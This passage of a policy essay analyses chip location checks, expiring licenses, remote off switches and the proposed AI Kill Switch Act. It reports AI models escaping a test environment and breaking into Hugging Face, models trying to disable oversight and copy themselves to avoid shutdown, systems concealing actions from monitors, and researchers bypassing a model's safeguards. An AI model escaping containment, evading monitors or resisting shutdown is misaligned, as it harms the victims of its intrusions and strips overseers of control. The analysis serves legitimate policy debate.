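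In 2016 the FBI tried to use Apple's signing key for access. It obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case when an outside party supplied another way to unlock the phone.

iCloud makes the point even better than updates do. Apple has held the keys to most of its customers' backups for years and has answered warrants with them, and nobody has reported a mass theft of those keys. Anyone who claims that such an arrangement must end in disaster has to explain why this one has not.

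Hackers have exploited the signing systems of other companies. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at about two dozen organizations, including the US commerce secretary's. In 2020 Russian hackers slipped malicious code into updates that the software company SolarWinds then signed and sent to thousands of customers.

A company would also use an access key differently from the key that signs its updates. It signs updates when it chooses, with a few trusted employees, and a malicious update leaves a copy on the victim's device that researchers can find. With an access key, it would have to act on requests from thousands of police officers it does not know, and misuse of the key may leave no trace outside the company. Some requests may come from impostors. Bloomberg News reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses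 and phone numbers to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. Keeping a key secure would not prevent that kind of deception. The experience with update keys is good evidence that a careful company can keep a powerful key from thieves, but much weaker evidence that it can use one every day on strangers' instructions without being deceived.

### Official advice after Salt Typhoon and the EU's plans

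In December 2024, Jeff Greene of CISA advised the public to encrypt text messages and calls, telling reporters that "encryption is your friend." Later that month, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications and gave the app Signal as an example.

An FBI official on the same press call made a narrower recommendation, for "responsibly managed encryption." The bureau uses this phrase for encryption that the provider can undo when it receives a court order, so the FBI had not abandoned its old position. Such encryption would still have kept Salt Typhoon from reading messages as they crossed a carrier's network, because the app's provider would have held the key. It would not have protected users if the hackers had then broken into the provider. CISA's advice protects against both interception and a breach of the provider, so it is better for anyone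 a foreign intelligence service is likely to target.

In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap for giving police lawful access to data. It planned to assess in 2026 which technologies could give police access to encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and to improve cross-border interception by 2027. It also wanted to give Europol, the EU's police agency, new decryption tools from 2030. Tools for opening seized devices would not require companies to change their products, so most of the arguments against built-in access do not apply to them. The 2026 assessment might lead to a duty on companies, but the Commission had not chosen a technology or proposed such a duty when it published the roadmap.

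Since August 2026, a separate EU law has let judicial authorities in one member state order data directly from a company in another. The company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The law does not require anyone to decrypt data. If the EU later added that requirement, a company could have eight hours to check that an urgent order from a foreign court was genuine and hand over someone's decrypted messages.

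## Location checks and remote shut-off in AI chips

The US government backed the Clipper chip, and the British government served its notice on Apple, so that the authorities could read people's data. Some proposals for AI chips would go further and let anyone with the right key disable the chips.

The proposals grew out of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but export officials have no reliable way to learn where a chip ends up, as the think tank IAPS explained in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in *The Chip Security Act*, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had the same central estimate, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

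A chip could help enforce the rules by reporting its location, counting its work, stopping when a license expires, or shutting down on remote command. All four methods rely on digital signatures. A private key is used to sign a message, and the matching public key can be used to check the signature but not to produce one. The damage from a stolen private key therefore depends on which key it is and what the chip does when it receives a valid signature.

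### A signed reply and the speed of light

To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has and returns it, and the server times the round trip. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If c is the speed of light and the reply arrives after time t, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

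d ≤ ct/2

because the signal has to travel both ways. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away and the mainland is farther, so a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is in neither. A 14-millisecond reply would not rule out Hainan, though the chip could still be in Malaysia on a slow connection. The real distance is usually well below the limit, because light moves about a third more slowly in optical fiber and cables rarely run straight.

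The owner of a smuggled chip can delay its reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in China cannot appear to be close to Singapore. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles. Either is accurate enough to tell most countries apart, but not two neighboring data centers. The check also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company that rents one in Malaysia over the internet.

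Modern AI chips can already sign messages to prove their identity. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that adding a location check would not take much work (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The same article reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

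The weak point of location checks is the chip's private key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract it. A smuggler could then put the key in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer every check on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

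The manufacturer would normally hold a master key that certifies which chip keys are genuine. Someone who stole it could certify keys for chips that do not exist, or a false key in place of a real chip's. That would ruin the system as a check on smuggling, but it would not let the thief stop a chip or see what it was computing. A thief who wanted information would do better to break into the computers that store the results of the location checks, which would show roughly where the chips are and who owns them.

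### Counting a chip's work

Regulators are interested in how much computing a company does because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 290 days. If each chip kept a signed count of its calculations, an inspector could add up the counts and see whether a company had done enough computing to train such a model.

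The total would not show what the company had used the chips for, because training a model and answering customers' questions take the same kind of arithmetic. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed that chips also store occasional fingerprints of the model being trained. The developer would later have to produce a record of the training run that matched them.

A metered chip needs a private key, which the manufacturer would certify as it does for location checks, and a counter that the owner cannot reset and that keeps its value when the power is off. An owner with a stolen chip key could underreport the chip's work. An intruder who reached the collected reports could learn when a lab was training a model and on what scale, which would be useful to a rival or a foreign government. Much of this data already exists. The Center for AI Safety points out that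 data center operators track each chip's power use, which could reveal a lab's training schedule.

Designers could add a limit to a chip's meter, which otherwise only counts and cannot stop anything. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that restrict how many other chips they can connect to. Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, so an intruder who could lower that limit might halt a training run without turning off any chips.

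### Licenses that run out

An expiring license is a signed file that lets a chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies a new license. The chip needs the issuer's public key, a clock or counter that the owner cannot turn back, and firmware (a device's built-in software) that enforces the limit. The issuer, perhaps the manufacturer or the Commerce Department, keeps the private key. In a 2024 paper, the research organization RAND described a version called offline licensing, which does not require the chip to have an internet connection.

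A thief who stole the issuer's private key could license smuggled chips indefinitely. In a simple design, the thief could not use the key to stop anyone's chip, because the chip accepts only permissions to run. An attacker could stop the chips by destroying the key or disabling the computers that use it, which would keep the issuer from issuing licenses.

Suppose licenses last 90 days, chips expire evenly over that period, and owners renew on the last day. If ransomware shut down the issuer for 30 days, a third of the chips would stop. If owners always renewed with 30 days left, no chips would stop in the first 30 days of an outage, but half would stop by day 60. Longer licenses give more protection against outages, but they also let a smuggled chip run longer before it stops because its owner can't renew the license.

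Such a failure can happen without an attacker. In December 2018, a certificate that nobody had meant as an off switch expired in Ericsson software used by the British carrier O2, and tens of millions of people lost mobile data for most of a day.

The issuer could reduce both risks by dividing its key among several institutions. If any k of n holders can sign a license together, a thief has to compromise k of them to forge one, and an attacker has to disable n − k + 1 to prevent renewals. If any three of five holders can sign, for example, the thief and the attacker each have to reach three. Clipper's split needed both of its agencies, so it would have stopped working if either one did. Dividing the key gives a customer much less protection against a government that persuades the holders not to renew, which might worry a foreign buyer more than hackers do.

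### A command to stop

A remote off switch would act at once. The chip would need the controller's public key and software that always listened for a signed command. Whoever held the private key could stop every connected chip that accepted it, so someone who stole it could shut down data centers in many countries within minutes. An attacker who disabled a license issuer would instead have to keep it disabled until licenses expired, which would give owners some warning.

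The switch would also work poorly against smugglers, who could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet or filtering its traffic, while a law-abiding company would leave the chip connected. This is a good reason to prefer expiring licenses for enforcing export rules, even though they depend on the issuer.

Nvidia already holds keys that are nearly as sensitive. Its chips accept firmware that the company has signed, so an attacker with the keys could sign firmware that disables the chips, but would still have to get the owner to install it. A location check delivered through an ordinary update would rely on this existing signing system. But in 2022 the hacking gang Lapsus$ stole and leaked two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software. The certificates did not control chip firmware, but criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia's.

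### The dispute over the H20

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to set standards for tracking exported chips. The House bill had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for sale in China under the export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and could be shut down remotely.

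The regulator published no evidence. American experts had said such features were feasible, and lawmakers wanted to require one of them, but neither fact shows that the H20 had any of them. China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to raise doubts about Nvidia's. Its concern about future chips was still reasonable, since American politicians were openly discussing how to track them.

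Nvidia answered in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such control and argued that they never should. It said a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers," a flaw that the owner could not remove and a single point of failure for everything that depended on the chip. It cited the Clipper chip as proof, saying that researchers had found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the chip's software.

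This account of Clipper is imprecise, because the flaw Blaze found only let users evade the police. The closest parallel in a location check is extracting a chip's key, which makes the check less useful but does little harm to an honest owner. Nvidia's argument about single points of failure is much better. It applies to an off switch and a license issuer, but not to a server that only times a chip's replies, because the chip keeps working if that server fails.

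Nvidia also made an exception for "optional software features, controlled by the user," such as finding a lost phone. By that test, a location check that customers chose to install would not be a backdoor.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome because it earns money on a chip wherever the chip ends up, and foreign customers may prefer a supplier that does not report to Washington. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in a recent quarter. At a hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his bill, which would have restricted chip exports. Nvidia's technical argument may still be right, but its commercial interest is a reason to check its statements about feasibility against what it builds.

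### Nvidia's own tracking software

By December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could determine which country a chip was in. Chinascope, relaying Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that the software worked by measuring communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. That month Nvidia announced a data center monitoring service that customers could choose to install. It collects data on power, temperature, use and errors. Nvidia said the service could not change how a chip worked and that the company would publish the source code for the program that runs on customers' machines.

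Nvidia now calls the service Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that rent AI chips to others. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 chips already use it.

For those companies the software is no longer optional, so it no longer fits the exception Nvidia made in 2025. It still cannot turn a chip off, and Nvidia imposed the requirement without waiting for a law. The company has not said when the requirement begins or what happens to a customer that refuses. Voltgrid News adds that the signed reports work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and that a well-resourced adversary could still fake a location.

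Customers can inspect the program on their own machines, but the data goes to a portal that Nvidia runs, and Nvidia's remote service verifies the signatures. An intruder in Nvidia's systems could learn where many of the world's AI chips are and how heavily they are being used. Nvidia already collects this data to help customers manage their equipment, and a law requiring customers to take part would increase the amount an intruder could steal.

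### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Two weeks later Nvidia decided to require its own tool, which makes Foster's account easy to believe.

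In June the Republican sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports. A timed signal to a trusted server would qualify, but so would periodic inspections or a reliable company's signed statement that it still had all its chips. The department could therefore carry out the law without adding anything to a chip. The amendment exempts chips inside the United States and any that their makers neither design nor market for AI data centers. These exemptions cover most of the equipment Nvidia mentioned in its warning, which included CT scanners, air traffic radar and game consoles.

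CSET's *Export Controls* recommends timed signals supplemented by a small number of physical inspections. Inspections would catch an extracted key because an inspector could see that the chip was gone. The bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company with advance notice could hide the evidence. Rehman also found that the first version of the bill allowed 180 days, not a year, to impose the basic requirement.

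The June text of the bill does not order a kill switch, but it does not clearly prohibit one either, although the Center for AI Safety says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The text states that nothing in it may be construed to direct the commerce secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." It also preserves the government's other powers over exports. Within two years, the secretary would have to consider stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and could then require them.

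The same group says that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. But Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and demand that information from companies. Such a record would resemble the carriers' lists of wiretap targets. A smuggling ring that stole it could see which of its chips the department still believed to be in Malaysia and which it had lost track of. After the 2023 theft of the commerce secretary's email, the department would have to assume that Chinese hackers would also try to get the record.

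Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense bill on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote that Scott's was the last approval the Chip Security Act and two other bills needed to join the package. Congress had not released the final text by December 4, so the exact requirements could still change.

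### What an open design can protect

Supporters of controls in chips say the word "backdoor" hides important differences. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, argues that such controls need neither secret monitoring nor an insecure way into the chip. James Petrie and others go further and propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," in which a separate processor would check whether the AI chip was following agreed rules. The processor would sit next to the chip, inside a case that shows or resists tampering. They want the hardware and software to be open so that a customer or a foreign government can examine them.

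This answer is largely right for location checks. If the program is open, customers can confirm that it only signs a number, and they can compare the published code with the program they run. Clipper's encryption method, by contrast, was classified. An open design would also let outsiders look for errors before millions of chips depended on it. They would still have to trust the chipmaker, since published plans do not prove that a factory followed them.

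Publishing the code offers less protection when a chip depends on an expiring license. Anyone could confirm that the chip stops only when its license runs out, but an attacker could still stop it by disabling the issuer. The attacker could also learn from the code how long the outage had to last. The designers could let the chip keep running when it can't reach the issuer, but then a smuggler could avoid the shut-off by disconnecting it. They could instead let it run slowly, which would protect some hospital or research systems from a sudden halt but might not be enough for a service with many users.

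That trade-off may soon reach Congress. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and verification of that license before the chip could connect. Foster has not yet said publicly who would issue the licenses, how long they would last, or what a chip should do if the issuer does not respond.

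## The AI Kill Switch Act and the power to order a shutdown

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can stop it without any special feature in the chips. Frontier labs mostly sell access this way, using their servers to answer customers' requests over the internet. A bill in Congress would require the largest labs to keep the ability to shut off that service and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutoff.

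Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then have more influence, because Democrats take control of the House in January and have elected him chair of their caucus.

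### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) imposes duties on companies that offer an AI system to others and meet two conditions. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

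The first test is close to California's threshold of 10^26 calculations. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 calculations a second per chip, that comes to about 7 × 10^25 calculations. But the federal threshold would depend on rental prices. If they halved, a developer could do twice as much computing before the bill applied.

If "such technology" in the revenue test means one particular model, a developer might have no duties for a new model until the January after its release at the earliest, because the model earned nothing the year before. The department could close this gap when it updates both definitions by rule, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill's passage and every year after that.

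### What the companies would have to be able to do

The department would act through CISA, which helped carriers look for Salt Typhoon. CISA would require each company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's staff, states that companies would also have to be able to throttle, or slow down, a system. The bill itself requires CISA to consider throttling and other milder measures when it writes the rules, including disabling a single capability and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. CISA must also consider whether any of these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure.

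The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. CISA could investigate a company it suspected of having no working control, and would publish voluntary standards within 180 days. But a company that had never tried to stop its largest model might discover the difficulties only in an emergency.

### When the department could give an order

Before ordering a shutdown, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

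- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

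Only the item about deaths and economic damage requires actual harm. Concealment could include a coding agent leaving a failed test out of a log its developer uses for monitoring. The main safeguard against treating such a lapse as an emergency is the requirement that the secretary's order be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

In another respect, the power is narrower than the sponsors suggest. The secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, not because a system looked dangerous, though Lieu's staff described the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm."

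The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and operating data, notify users where it could, and confirm to the department that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company could lose a week's business before it got an answer. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

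The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for violating its ordinary duties and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would take in more than it paid in fines if it kept the model running. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company would find a judge's order much harder to ignore.

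### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing open-source AI. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skills in an internal evaluation that prompted them to attempt complex attacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had not yet released the other, according to Lieu's staff and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

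*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes how OpenAI then changed its emergency procedures. An AI monitor reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI said this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

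The bill might not have applied to the incident, although Lieu's staff wrote that it addresses the problems the incident exposed. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and the break-in began in a structured test. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast also reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude the unreleased model.

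A lawyer for the government could answer both points. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the models left it. OpenAI was also earning money from other models, and the bill refers to any covered technology "of such covered entity," which might include an unreleased model. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI would have had a good argument that the exclusion protected it.

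The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which probably explains the poor fit. Models from Anthropic and Meta also later hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), so the same doubt would arise in those cases. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers outside the test.

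### Who holds the switch

Lieu told CNBC that a developer needs the ability to shut a model down, "or the government has to have ability to shut it down." The bill provides for the first arrangement. The company maintains the shutdown control, the secretary "may order" the company to act, and the company confirms that it has. The bill does not give the department a password, a key or a connection to the company's systems.

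Wiretap orders work similarly, but the bill gives companies less protection than CALEA gives carriers. A judge approves a criminal wiretap before it starts, whereas the secretary could order a shutdown alone and a court would review it afterward. The bill also lacks CALEA's rules that a carrier employee must activate each tap and that agencies may not demand a particular design. CISA might try to make companies connect their controls to a government system, and a court would have to decide whether the duty to "maintain a technical capability" requires this.

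A company could also remove its own staff from the process. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues," according to Scribner. OpenAI intends these for dangerous behavior by its models, but if a lab let a message from CISA trigger the same procedure, the department could in effect shut down a model without anyone at the lab approving it. A sentence modeled on CALEA, requiring an employee to approve every shutdown the government orders, would rule out both possibilities.

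An intruder who took over a government-held switch could stop every covered company's models at once. If the companies hold the controls, an intruder at the department can only send messages, which the companies' staff can check. Operating the controls directly would require breaking into each company separately. The drawback is that a company can delay or refuse. A government-held switch would overcome a refusal, but a fine or a court order might do so with much less risk.

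The bill's critics have compared it with the Clipper chip. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) calls the proposed shutdown capability a backdoor, meaning a deliberately built vulnerability that attackers will try to exploit. *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), given to a Senate committee, mentions Salt Typhoon and Hugging Face together, but it does so to argue that carriers need stronger defenses and that the government should require tests of AI models before release. The parallel between shutdown controls and wiretap systems is therefore an inference from how the two laws work.

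O'Grady makes the same mistake as Nvidia about the Clipper chip's flaw, which only helped users evade wiretaps. "Backdoor" also describes the bill poorly, because a developer that stops its own model is using a control it already has, and the government gets no access.

### An outage instead of a leak

O'Grady acknowledges that Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Salt Typhoon's victims can never get back the information it stole. Misusing a shutdown control would not give anyone conversations or model weights. The developer would notice within minutes and could restart the model once it regained control.

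But an outage can cause harm before the service returns. O'Grady points out that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency cases may not be able to wait an hour, even if a company that uses one to draft advertisements can wait a day. Customers who can switch to another lab's model would lose less, unless the attacker had stopped several labs at once.

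A shutdown control would probably attract different intruders too. A spy service gains from staying hidden, and turning off a famous product would reveal its presence immediately. Extortionists, or a hostile government that saved its access for a crisis, would have more use for the control.

The bill could put information at risk by letting the department identify particular accounts, users and patterns of use for a company to suspend. A foreign hacking group would like to see that list, though it would be less useful than a list of wiretap targets, because a user whose account stops working learns of the suspicion anyway. The patterns might be more useful, since they could show the group how the government recognizes its activity. Companies would also send incident reports within 15 days, and these would become a target once the department stored them.

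### Forged orders, stolen controls and coerced employees

Someone could impersonate the department and forge a shutdown order. The bill contains no procedure for checking that an order is genuine, and staff facing a possible fine of $20 million a day might comply before verifying it. Hackers have already used forged emergency requests to obtain customers' data from Apple and Meta. An intruder in CISA's email system could even send the order from a real official's address.

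A forged shutdown order would be harder to pass off than a forged data request, though. Large companies answer police requests all the time, but an order to turn off a frontier model would be rare, and senior managers would want to discuss it with CISA. The department could fine a company only after giving it a chance to be heard, so the company could spend an hour checking the order with little risk of a fine. Even if the company obeyed at once, it would have to confirm the shutdown to the department, which would then discover the forgery.

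An intruder could instead take over the company's own controls. The bill would not create this danger for hosted models, because developers can already switch those off. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that stopping a system locally is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable."

The Act could still make the weakness worse. A frontier model runs on many machines, and stopping all of them may now take several engineers working on different systems. A company that has to act as soon as practicable might replace that process with one fast control. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, already sells Agent Kill Switch. Scribner reports that it can stop a single request, an agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials that agents need. Such a control is useful in an emergency, but an intruder would want it for the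 same reason that Salt Typhoon wanted the account that managed more than 100,000 routers.

Threats or bribes might also persuade an employee to shut a model down. Requiring several people to approve each shutdown would make that harder, but it would take longer in a real emergency. Threats or bribes could also lead an employee to block a genuine shutdown order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), warns that a capable AI system might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise stop it.

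### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

A genuine shutdown order can also be a mistake. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. The department told the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it announced that day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

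The department used export controls, which it had never before applied to foreigners' use of a frontier model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). On June 26 the government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counted 18 days of lost access.

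Anthropic said the government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The R Street Institute quoted a cybersecurity expert who had reviewed the findings and thought the researchers had only asked what "normal defenders would ask AI." CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, wrote that the shutdown hurt the people who defend networks. But the government had reason to worry about a model that could write working attacks, and outsiders cannot tell how serious officials thought the danger was.

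Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of going to court, and nobody has tested whether the order was lawful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether giving customers access to a model is a "release" of technology under the export rules. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined the order, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

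Anthropic obeyed the government's order by turning off two models worldwide within hours, although no law required it to have that ability and the government could not have done it alone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, but the company refused. The shutdown lasted 18 days, probably much longer than a hacker could have kept Anthropic from restoring its service.

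Rozenshtein's main objection was that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The bill would improve on this by listing the triggers, requiring a proportionate response, giving the company a way to appeal and making the department report to Congress. It would also partly address Rasser's complaint that officials have only blunt tools, because CISA would have to consider a range of measures.

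Lieu's staff presented the bill as a replacement for the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law. But the bill probably would not have authorized the June order, because a report that someone could get around a model's safeguards is not obviously a covered incident. The bill also doesn't limit the export controls, so the Commerce Department could send the same letter again.

### The case for requiring a switch

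Supporters point to a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited controlled tests in which advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers to avoid a shutdown. A company that has to devise a shutdown method during an incident may choose a bad one.

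Some supporters also expect the duty to help business. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers. That is plausible for a bank or a hospital, which would want to know that a faulty agent could be stopped. But if the ability wins customers, developers have a reason to build it even without the duty.

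Vermeer gives a better argument for a law. A company that stops its own model loses revenue and may fall behind competitors, so it may hesitate even when stopping is easy. An order would take the decision away from the people who would bear those losses. It might also protect a cautious company, whose managers could tell shareholders that they had no choice. Some in the industry are open to the idea. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches in September, according to Hall.

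The secretary cannot order a response to an incident that the developer has missed. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks specially, so the monitor may do better against ordinary misbehavior, but an AI system that hides its actions well is the one most in need of a shutdown.

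### What a shutdown would cover

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The bill is fairly clear about who would use it, since the homeland security secretary decides and the company carries out the order. It is less clear about when, because a trigger as broad as "concealment" leaves most of the judgment to the secretary.

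The least settled point is what the order would turn off. Many companies build products on another company's model, and an order to stop the model would stop all of those products too. Some customers also run a copy of a model on machines the developer does not control. The bill requires a company to be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity," and CISA could read that phrase to include the customers' copies.

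If the shutdown duty covered models running on other people's computers, developers would have to build a remote control into them. Developers can already stop the models they host, but this control would be a new access point created by the mandate. An intruder who took it over could reach into hospitals or banks that run their own copy partly to avoid depending on the developer. Congress could prevent this by limiting the duty to systems that developers operate themselves.

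A narrower duty would not cover some dangerous systems. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data center. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, creates new logins for itself and feeds the firm false records. Under the license, the developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines, so it cannot stop the agent. The firm might well earn less than $500 million from the technology, in which case the bill would not cover it either.

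Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to shut down. Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect them, since a developer cannot change the copies that people already have. A thief who stole a lab's model weights could likewise run a copy that the lab could not shut down. The bill would therefore work better against a fault in an ordinary commercial service than against a system that had already spread beyond its developer.

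### Cutting the electricity

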